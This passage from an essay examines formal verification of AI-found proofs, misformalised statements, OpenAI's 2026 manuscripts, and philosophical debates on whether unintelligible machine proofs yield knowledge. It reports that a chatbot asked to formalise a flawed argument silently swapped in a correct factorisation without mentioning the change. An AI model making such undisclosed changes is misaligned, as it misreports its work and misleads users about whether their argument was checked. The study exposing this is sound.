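Checking what a theorem says is often much easier than following its proof. A reader needs the statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, but can ignore the proof, which comes after the `:=`. Someone who knows Lean could spot the error in Xena's version of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, although the proof of the correct version takes 13 million lines. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also easy because experts had vetted Mathlib's version before a proof existed.

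This works less well in fields whose basic definitions are missing from Mathlib. Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The code was needed just to state the conjecture, and the file did not begin to prove it.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because it has a proof. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, whose statement is in an AI-written library named Tau Ceti. The file with the statement depends on over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

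He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem claims that the list is complete, so if someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. This argument doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it covers every group, so people still need to read the 5,600 lines. That is a lot of work, but less than reading the printed proof, which Yu and Jia put at around ten thousand journal pages.

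Mistakes in shared definitions can also spread to every theorem that uses them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced formalisers (2026) warn against calls to formalise the whole subject as fast as possible. They support the goal but think doing it badly would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

### The prose that comes with the code

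AI companies often release a formal proof together with an ordinary paper. The formal proof establishes only the theorem, though readers naturally assume that it also confirms the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show the difference with a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave an OpenAI chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Their proof relied on an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

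Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives where the code needs five. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean code shows a theorem to be correct. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

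None of this weakens the theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to understand it. An author could study the AI-written paper and give a fluent talk on it, yet explain an argument that no program had checked and that might be wrong even though the theorem is true.

### How human checking compares

No mathematician can personally verify every result they use, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck". Without machine checking, mathematicians rely on authors and referees, and referees don't check everything.

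Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, turned to proof assistants after finding an error in his own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on material from a paper he had written years earlier, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During the lectures, Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated, though a weaker one was good enough. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and had used it without noticing the mistake. In a 2014 essay he concluded that when a trusted author gives a hard technical argument that resembles correct ones, it is "hardly ever checked in detail". This also offers some support for Tao's rule, since he found the error while explaining the work to an expert.

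Referees tried to check all of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Hales announced his proof in 1998, part of it done with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years their leader reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

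Hales was unhappy with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take about twenty years. The team finished in August 2014. According to Yu and Jia, the formal proof has roughly half a million lines, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary steps when the kernel checks them. During the project, the team published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal.

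The referees were specialists who could question an author and who gave the proof far more effort than most papers get. They could not settle whether it was correct, but checking it with the kernel did. Anyone who accepts ordinary published theorems because of peer review has little reason to be more suspicious of a theorem whose statement has been carefully audited and whose proof several kernels have accepted.

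### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how far careful auditing can lag behind. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented OpenAI's papers, which concerned 372 problems, as results from an unreleased model and set out a protocol for revising them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

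OpenAI withdrew three preprints within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error destroyed the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A complete formal proof would have caught the mistake, because the kernel would have rejected the step where the sign changed. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. More than a month after the release, Xena still mentioned only the three withdrawals. That is encouraging, though the number partly depends on how many people had read the papers closely by then.

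Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

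OpenAI had never claimed that every file covered the main theorem of the corresponding paper. Buzzard suspects that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations. But a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been wrong about one in eight of these theorems.

That leaves about 250 theorems whose code at least states the main result. For each, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the paper, compile the code, list its axioms and check the proof with a second kernel. Buzzard has no reason to think any of them will fail these checks. The work takes some skill in Lean and occasionally a very large computer.

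## Whether people can know a theorem through a proof that nobody understands

By the end of November 2026, anyone who had followed the checks could say that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody could fully explain why. Did those people know it was true, or did they only have good reason to believe it? Philosophers have argued about a version of this question since 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

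### The four-colour theorem

Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that he could always colour a map with four colours so that countries sharing a border had different ones. As Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken tell the story, he asked his brother for a proof, and his brother asked the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who didn't have one either. Appel and Haken, of the University of Illinois, found a proof in 1976.

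The proof starts from the assumption that some maps need five colours. Among those maps, we can choose one with as few countries as possible. If it contained a country with exactly three neighbours, we could shrink that country until it disappeared. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the country itself. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, which contradicts the assumption, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

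A list of reducible arrangements is enough to prove the theorem if every map contains at least one of them. Kempe's attempted proof of 1879 followed this plan. Every flat map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he had only a few cases to consider, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger arrangements. They did much of the work of compiling the list by hand, and a computer checked that every arrangement was reducible. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* gives the number of arrangements as 1,834, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,482. Simanaitis's *The Four-Color Problem* (2013) gives the computer's running time as the equivalent of 50 days.

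Other mathematicians could read the argument that the list was complete, but they could not go through the computer's part by hand. Georges Gonthier has since produced a formal proof of the whole theorem. Nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem was of a new kind. He held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can check all of it, and no mathematician had done this for the four-colour theorem. Anyone who believed the theorem was therefore also relying on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, and the evidence for that premise comes from experience. Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem empirically, much as they know the temperature from a thermometer. Most philosophers had thought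 of mathematical knowledge as a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that long calculations by hand also depend on the empirical assumption that the person doing them made no mistakes. On their view, mathematics had always been partly empirical, and Appel and Haken's proof did not change that. Swart (1980) argued instead that all mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them, but he still saw a need for a new status between conjecture and theorem.

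In 1998, Tyler Burge replied by comparing the computer to memory. Someone who proves a lemma on Monday and uses it to prove a theorem on Tuesday has to remember having proved the lemma. By Tymoczko's reasoning, the theorem would then be empirical, since it relies on the premise that her memory works. Burge thinks she infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, without using any premise about her memory. She is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. Burge says the same about Appel and Haken's computer, which carried out their reasoning for them. A thermometer is different, because reading one involves more than reasoning.

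Burge's entitlement lasts only until a reason for doubt turns up, and Lean users got one in July 2026, when the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Someone who knows about that bug can't simply assume that the kernel works. Their reasons for trusting it again, such as the agreement of several independent checkers, are partly empirical. So Tymoczko's premise applies again, at least for people who know about the bug. But a mathematician who finds a mistake in her old notes also has to recheck them, and nobody concludes that she can't know her own lemmas.

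Burge and Tymoczko both think that people know the four-colour theorem, but they disagree about what sort of knowledge it is. This disagreement matters a good deal for the philosophy of mathematics but much less for deciding whether to rely on the theorem.

### Knowing things through other people

John Hardwig's 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence* describes a physics paper by 99 authors on how long certain short-lived particles last. No single author could have done the experiment, and many did not know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. In Hardwig's view, either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group and no individual has it.

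He also proposed that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Scientists depend on others in this way for much of what they know. They believe it by testimony, which means that they believe it because a source they trust reports it, without having the reasons themselves.

In Hardwig's example, somebody had worked out each number in the paper. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis in November could trace their belief back to people like Sutherland and Rubinstein, who had not followed the proof either. They had excellent reasons to think the code was correct, but these were different from the reasons in the code. Hardwig's principle, as stated, allows this because it only requires the expert to have good reasons, but he was not writing about cases in which nobody has followed the argument.

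Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, sets a much stricter standard in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he says he will not know that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He values the process of doubting, and borrows an example from David Bessis in which someone tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and comes to see why it is impossible.

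This is a good description of how people learn mathematics, but it is too demanding as a standard for knowledge. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, since few have worked through the proof.

### Transferability

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts that mathematicians take many results from other specialisms on trust, but thinks they want to see for themselves in the core of their own research. He thinks ordinary proofs make this possible because they are transferable, meaning that a relevant expert would come to believe the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. A proof fails this test if the expert would also need to know where the steps came from or whether the author is honest.

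Easwaran wanted to explain why mathematicians don't accept probabilistic proofs. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which shows whether a large number n is probably prime. It picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices make it fail, so its chance of passing k independent rounds is at most

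1/4^k.

For ten rounds this is less than one in a million.

Suppose an author reports that 2047 passed ten rounds of the test, using the numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1024. The report is accurate, and anyone can repeat the calculations, but 2047 is not prime, since it equals 23 × 89. Every power of 2 passes the test, because 2^11 is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2047. Ten passes would be strong evidence if the author had picked the numbers at random. In a less obvious case, a reader would have to take the author's word that the numbers were random, so the argument isn't transferable. A long ordinary proof may be more likely to contain an error, but readers don't have to trust its author in this way.

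Critics doubt that this difference matters as much as Easwaran thinks. Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that such tests are transferable on any suitable definition. A suspicious reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers. Don Fallis, whose earlier work Easwaran was answering, argues in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs. Easwaran presents transferability mainly as a description of what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they should.

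The original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes part of the test. It doesn't depend on who wrote it, and an expert can examine any step they doubt. But no expert could consider all 17 million lines. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, find the same ambiguity in the four-colour theorem. The computer's work would be self-contained if it were written out in full, but mathematicians used a computer because the work was too long for them to do themselves. Tanswell and Berg aren't entirely convinced that 1,482 arrangements are beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

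### Shareability

*Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) defines a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that is also shareable. An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp its content and supposed correctness from some presentation of it, so what counts as a proof depends partly on human limits.

No single person has to understand the whole argument, because a group can divide up a very long proof, as mathematicians did with the classification of finite simple groups. But a valid derivation that no group of people could ever understand would not count as a proof. The reasoning of aliens so clever that Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to them one easy step from the axioms would not count either.

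Experts sometimes mistake a bad argument for a proof, and De Toffoli allows for this too. She says that a person is mathematically justified in believing a theorem if they have a shareable argument that meets the standards of the field and that someone has checked and accepted. Max Dehn published such an argument in 1910 for a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians used the lemma until 1929, when Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap, and nobody proved it until 1957. De Toffoli thinks it plausible that Dehn was justified despite the gap. On her account, a person would not be justified by a valid proof that nobody could ever follow.

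De Toffoli holds that people who vouch for a result should be able to set out an argument and defend it, so that others can find any mistake. People who cannot do this can still know a theorem by testimony, without being mathematically justified. This probably best describes Alpöge's position in November, when he had excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis but could not yet have defended the argument for it.

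The shorter version of the Lean proof makes it harder to say whether the argument is shareable. At ten minutes a line, ten people working full time could together check all 76,000 lines in a little over seven months. They might still not grasp the content, because someone can check every line of a long argument without seeing the idea that connects the lines.

### De Toffoli and Duede on the Riemann hypothesis

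In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, applied these ideas to Alpöge's release. They argue from three premises:

1. Mathematicians value proofs because proofs give them reasons for belief that do not rest on testimony.
2. In principle, anyone can go back and check a proof alone, without having to trust anyone else.
3. Proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable in order to justify belief in this way.

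The magazine's introduction to the article adds that people can neither understand nor share the AI proofs and have gained no insight from them. It concludes that mathematics is not under threat.

Whether the Riemann proof gives reasons that don't rest on testimony depends on what counts as testimony. A number theorist could read Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and the definitions behind it, download the code and run it through a checker she wrote herself. She would not have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, because a mistake by any of them should make the check fail. No step would rest on another person's word. She would be relying on a machine, but a mathematician who works on paper also relies on the paper to keep what she wrote.

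In a broader sense, though, testimony includes the reports of instruments, and the number theorist relies on her checker's report for every step. She can check the proof alone, as the second premise requires, but she does not have in mind the reasons for the steps, as a reader of an ordinary proof would.

De Toffoli and Duede therefore need the premise about intelligibility, which is a claim about the past. For most of history, nobody could check a proof that nobody could read, so only an intelligible proof could justify belief. Proof assistants have changed that, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that a program can check a formal proof whether or not it is intelligible. The lack of insight is a good reason to be disappointed with what mathematicians have gained so far, but it doesn't show that they don't know the theorem.

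Very few people will write their own checker, so most people's belief in the Riemann hypothesis rests on testimony, like their belief in Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some people who build and use proof assistants share the worry about intelligibility. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, Paulson (2023) expects mathematicians to be dissatisfied with a formal proof that they can't survey for themselves. He has long worked to make formal proofs readable. He wrote that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible justifications.

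### Opaque systems and transparent checkers

Duede had already considered AI-written proofs in his article with Kevin Davey, where he is more positive about them. Duede and Davey accept Burge's reply to Tymoczko, but only for programs that are mathematically transparent, meaning that their users could in principle say at any moment what the program is doing and how. For example, users could say that it is checking map 734 and has reached a particular stage.

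A neural network is not transparent. Suppose a mathematician trains one to identify maps that need no more than four colours, and it makes no mistakes on a set of test maps. She then runs it on Appel and Haken's list, and every item passes. This gives her strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but she can't say that the network did her reasoning for her, because nobody knows how it reached its answers. Duede and Davey say that the output of such a system, without other support, gives only inductive grounds for belief, based on the system's past performance.

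Duede and Davey reach a different verdict if the system also stores a formal proof. They hold that if a transparent checker accepts the proof, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for any person to check and nobody understands how the system found it.

That is almost exactly what happened in November, so on Duede's earlier account, people know the Riemann hypothesis. The two articles are compatible if the later one is about what makes a proof valuable, but in that case its title is easy to misread.

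A kernel's transparency also depends on who examines it. De Moura and Breitner could explain what a kernel does with a particular line of code, but most number theorists could not. A number theorist who hasn't studied the kernel therefore relies on testimony that it is transparent.

A theorem can also be misformalised. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe an early attempt to formalise a classical theorem about primes that defined "prime" so strictly that there weren't any, which made the theorem trivially true. People become confident in a definition by trying it out on many examples, which DeDeo and Duede point out is inductive evidence. So even if a checker gives a priori knowledge of a formal statement, the belief that the statement expresses what mathematicians mean is partly empirical.

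Tanswell and Berg hold that proofs written by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even after people or programs have checked them. Part of their argument is that nobody can be sure a model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. This is a real concern for a proof in ordinary prose, where a model might use a familiar word in a slightly different sense. It is much less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote the formal statement before the proof existed, and the kernel applies the definitions in the file whatever Claude may have meant by them.

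### An oracle with and without a certificate

Imagine a sealed box that answers yes or no to mathematical questions. It has answered 1,000 questions that people later settled by proof, and it was right every time. Somebody now asks it whether a famous conjecture is true, and it answers yes.

The record is good evidence, within limits. A thousand right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level), and that assumes the new question is like the old ones. The new question is probably harder, since people managed to settle the old ones.

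High odds may also not be enough for knowledge. Many philosophers deny that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery knows, before the draw, that it will lose. Easwaran points out that a probabilistic test gives better evidence than the lottery odds do, because its result depends on whether the claim is true. The box's record suggests that its answers also depend on whether the claims are true.

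Next, the box prints a certificate. This is a formal proof of the conjecture, several million lines long, and a program that anyone can run accepts it. Nobody can follow the proof. Here is what each view implies, extending those that were not written with such a box in mind:

| View | The box answers yes | A program accepts the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tymoczko | People can know the answer empirically, if the record is good enough | They still know it empirically, now through the program |
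| Hardwig | Belief is reasonable if the record gives good reason to trust the box as an expert | Belief is reasonable, on much better grounds |
| Easwaran | The answer is not transferable | Each step is transferable, but the whole is a borderline case |
| De Toffoli | People may know it by testimony | The same, unless a group of people could grasp the argument |
| Duede and Davey | People have inductive grounds only | People know it a priori, if the program is transparent |
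| Proofs and Prompts | People don't know it | They don't know it until they have studied the proof |

Burge's view is harder to classify. He thinks people are entitled by default to believe what an apparently rational source tells them, so he might say they are entitled to believe the box before it prints anything.

Tymoczko imagined a similar case, in which Martians come to accept a theorem whenever a brilliant mathematician called Simon says he has proved it. He thought that relying on a computer was an appeal to authority of the same form. The comparison fits the box's bare answer well. But calling both the bare answer and the certificate empirical misses the most important difference between them, which is that people don't need to trust the box to accept the certificate. The certificate would be just as convincing if the box had been wrong 999 times, or if nobody knew where the file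 had come from.

Something close to both cases occurred within three weeks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with a certificate. Alpöge announced a proof of the abc conjecture on 7 December but did not release it, so people could judge the claim only by his record. His record was impressive, but it was not enough to establish the conjecture as a theorem.

### Knowing that and knowing why

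People can know that something is true without knowing why, in mathematics as elsewhere. Shortly after the Riemann proof came out, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He was already calling it a theorem.

A standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Gary McGuire and colleagues established this with a computer search that found no 16-clue puzzle with a unique solution. Tanswell and Berg doubt that anybody still thinks it worth looking for an error in the search. But the search doesn't explain why the minimum is 17, and there may be no neat explanation to find.

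The four-colour theorem is in a similar position. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, written more than twenty years after the original proof, Thomas described a newer proof that he had helped to find, and still called the result "not yet fully understood". By then most mathematicians had accepted the theorem.

A proof that people can follow may also fail to explain its theorem. A group could divide up a proof with hundreds of separate cases, check them all and still not see why every case works. Such a proof would be both transferable and shareable. Conversely, an incorrect proof can teach people a lot. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Epistemic Value of Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Kempe's attempted proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, was wrong, but Appel and Haken built their proof on its central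 idea.

People can also learn from testimony that a theorem is true much more easily than they can learn why. Someone who read a reliable report in November could have learned in a minute that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They could not have learned why from any report, because nobody had worked that out yet, and even a good explanation will help only readers who can follow it.

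## What an explanation adds to a correct proof

Two correct proofs of the same theorem can leave people able to do very different things. For example, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946 has one proof that gives no insight and another that anyone can follow.

### The chessboard without two corners

Someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares from a 64-square chessboard, leaving 62. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover what remains?

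One way to find out whether dominoes can cover the squares is to try every arrangement. A program finds the first uncovered square, puts a domino on it, either across or down, and moves on to the next. Whenever it gets stuck, it takes back the last domino and tries the other direction. A computer can run through all the possibilities in seconds, and it finds no covering, which is a proof if the program is correct.

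The other proof uses the colours. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Therefore no covering exists.

Both proofs settle the puzzle, but the colouring argument is more useful for new questions. It works unchanged on a 20 × 20 board without two opposite corners, as it does for every even size. The search has to start again, and this simple kind of search would never finish, because a complete 20 × 20 board has more than 10^48 coverings. A cleverer program could manage that board, but no program could try every even size.

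The colouring argument also helps when other squares are missing. There are 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard. In 992 of them the two squares have the same colour, so a covering is impossible. In the other 1,024 the colours balance, which doesn't prove that a covering exists. Here the search is more useful, because it produces a covering for any pair someone tries. Someone who ran it on all 1,024 pairs would see that it always succeeds and might look for a reason. The mathematician Ralph Gomory found one, using a closed path that visits every square once and always steps to a neighbour. The colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves stretches with an even number of squares, and dominoes can fill these end to end.

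Someone who has only memorised the answer to the puzzle may wrongly assume that it carries over to three dimensions. If we remove two opposite corners from a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, three two-cube bricks exactly fill the remaining space. A person who understands the colouring argument can see why it doesn't rule this out. If the small cubes alternate in colour, the opposite corners have different colours, so removing them leaves three cubes of each colour.

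The same idea works for other pieces. Suppose we remove one square and try to cover the rest with straight pieces three squares long. If we colour the diagonals with three colours in rotation, every piece covers one square of each colour. One colour has 22 squares and the others have 21 each, so the missing square must have the colour with 22. Repeating this with diagonals that run the other way leaves only four possible squares, and all four work. A search could find the same four squares, but it wouldn't show why there are only four.

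### What it takes to understand a proof

Mathematicians who defend the value of understanding often quote William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, however many theorems they prove. He thought most people who disliked the computer proof of the four-colour theorem did so because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it. He compared them to people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list.

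Thurston's main example was the derivative, which people can think of as the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or a set of rules for manipulating symbols. He listed seven such ways, then skipped to number 37, which only a specialist could follow. They all describe the same thing but help with different tasks. Someone who thinks of speed can see at once that the derivative of a ball's height is zero at the top of its flight, while the rules are better for calculating. Thurston observed that the differences begin to disappear when people translate these ideas into precise formal definitions. A formal proof can therefore be complete and still leave out much of what he valued.

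He was also defending his own work. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, citing his geometrisation work as an example because he had offered beautiful hints without ever publishing a full proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they called his essay eloquent but thought it described the understanding a teacher might want to give students. They complained that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" in published research.

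In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor compare Thurston's much-quoted essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers, and find that mathematicians give conflicting accounts of what proofs are for. Thurston's view still has strong support. In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed an open letter that called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight.

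Thurston didn't try to define understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, proposes that it consists of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will probably list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. Avigad thinks a theory of understanding only needs to describe such abilities precisely, and can leave open whether they belong to a student, a research community or a neural network.

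One of his examples has two proofs that are both easy to check. The numbers 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is too, since 65 = 8² + 1². This always happens, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm this, but the formula seems to come from nowhere. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is defined as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two norms is also a norm. This makes the formula less mysterious, because ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di).

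A reader can also see from this proof how to extend the result. Replacing i with √−2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4².

In an earlier version of the chapter, Avigad connects understanding with people's limited time, energy and memory. People value proofs that use these well, so how much a proof helps them depends partly on how much they can keep in mind. An AI system with different limits might be able to use a proof that is useless to people.

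In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) describe how someone comes to understand a particular proof. They start from Henri Poincaré's remark that most readers want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. On their account, a person understands a proof if she can rationally reconstruct its plan. The plan is a tree with the goal of proving the theorem at the top, smaller goals branching off below, and steps that someone can carry out directly at the bottom. The reader has to work out the shape of the tree and reproduce for herself the reasoning behind each branch.

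They illustrate this with a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The proof treats even and odd n separately. When n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and when n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). A reader can check this algebra line by line without thinking about the plan. To understand the proof, she has to see that it splits the problem into two cases, and why that was sensible to try for a question about evenness.

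Hamami and Morris allow for partial understanding, which they measure by how much of a proof's plan a person has reconstructed. This fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well. Alpöge's note gave experts the top levels of the plan, and Rubinstein's guide filled in more of it and listed what it left unproved, so readers can tell fairly precisely which parts are missing. It also doesn't matter much that an AI system found the proof. Hamami and Morris point out that people can construct a sensible plan for a proof even if its author found it by luck.

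On Hamami and Morris's account, a programmer could understand the chessboard search by reconstructing its whole plan, which is to try every position in order and go back when stuck. The programmer could still have no idea that colours matter. So understanding a proof is not always enough to understand why the theorem is true. They say only that it is usually a precondition for this and a means to it.

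### Correct proofs of little value and valuable mistakes

If understanding matters this much, correctness may account for less of a proof's value than people assume. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it. A proof is formally correct, in their sense, if someone could translate it into a formal system.

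Weatherall and Wolfson give two reasons why a correct proof is not enough. A computer could spend all day proving statements like 31,847 + 2,906 = 34,753, and mathematicians would learn nothing they care about. A proof of an interesting theorem can also fall short if it doesn't help people understand why the theorem holds. They even claim that proofs no mathematician can understand "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in".

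An unexplained proof can still be useful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed an assumption from many other theorems before anyone could fully explain it. Weatherall and Wolfson mention the argument that a theorem can be worth knowing because it helps prove others, but reply that clear proofs are still better, other things being equal. This is true, but it only shows that an unexplained proof is worth less than an explained one.

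Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is not necessary, partly because mistakes can be productive. In 1895 Poincaré founded the field now called algebraic topology with a paper full of errors, and he needed five supplements to deal with them. One of his false claims was that a particular test was enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. The mistake led him to a counterexample, and then to the Poincaré conjecture. They count four Fields Medals for work on the conjecture and its relatives, including one that Perelman declined.

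Weatherall and Wolfson concede that a failed proof isn't a proof, and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify their beliefs. They also doubt that anyone could find a proof that mathematicians accept but no formal system could express. So their examples show that incorrect work can be very valuable, but not that a finished proof needn't be correct.

Another objection to Weatherall and Wolfson is that someone can agree that proofs have other uses and still hold that formal correctness is what justifies belief in a theorem. They reply that logicians designed formal systems to describe how mathematicians already reasoned. Faulting a good proof for not fitting a formal system would be like saying that Mercury makes a mistake when it departs from the orbit Newton's theory predicts.

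They add that mathematicians almost never settle disagreements by formalising the disputed argument. This was fair for most of the subject's history, but a formal check removed the remaining doubt about the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Formal systems, which may have begun as descriptions of mathematical practice, are now part of it.

### Why AI proofs can be hard to learn from

Mathematicians often complain that AI-written proofs are hard to learn from. To find out whether such proofs have a style of their own, Li, Zhou and colleagues had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* (*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. For each proposition, the model received only the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could use. The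 researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

They measured the overlap by dividing the number of sources both proofs cite by the number that either cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five sources, for a score of 0.4. The three Claude Opus runs scored about 0.68 against one another but only about 0.37 against Heath.

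The AI proofs relied more on first principles than Heath's did. About 40% of the citations in the Claude Opus proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Heath. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, while Heath's averaged 314. Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion. The two proofs have no citations in common. Asking GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

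Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up" and suggest that it makes proofs harder to read. A good theorem lets readers use it without thinking about how it was proved, which matters if Avigad is right that people value proofs that save effort. But the researchers did not test their suggestion on readers.

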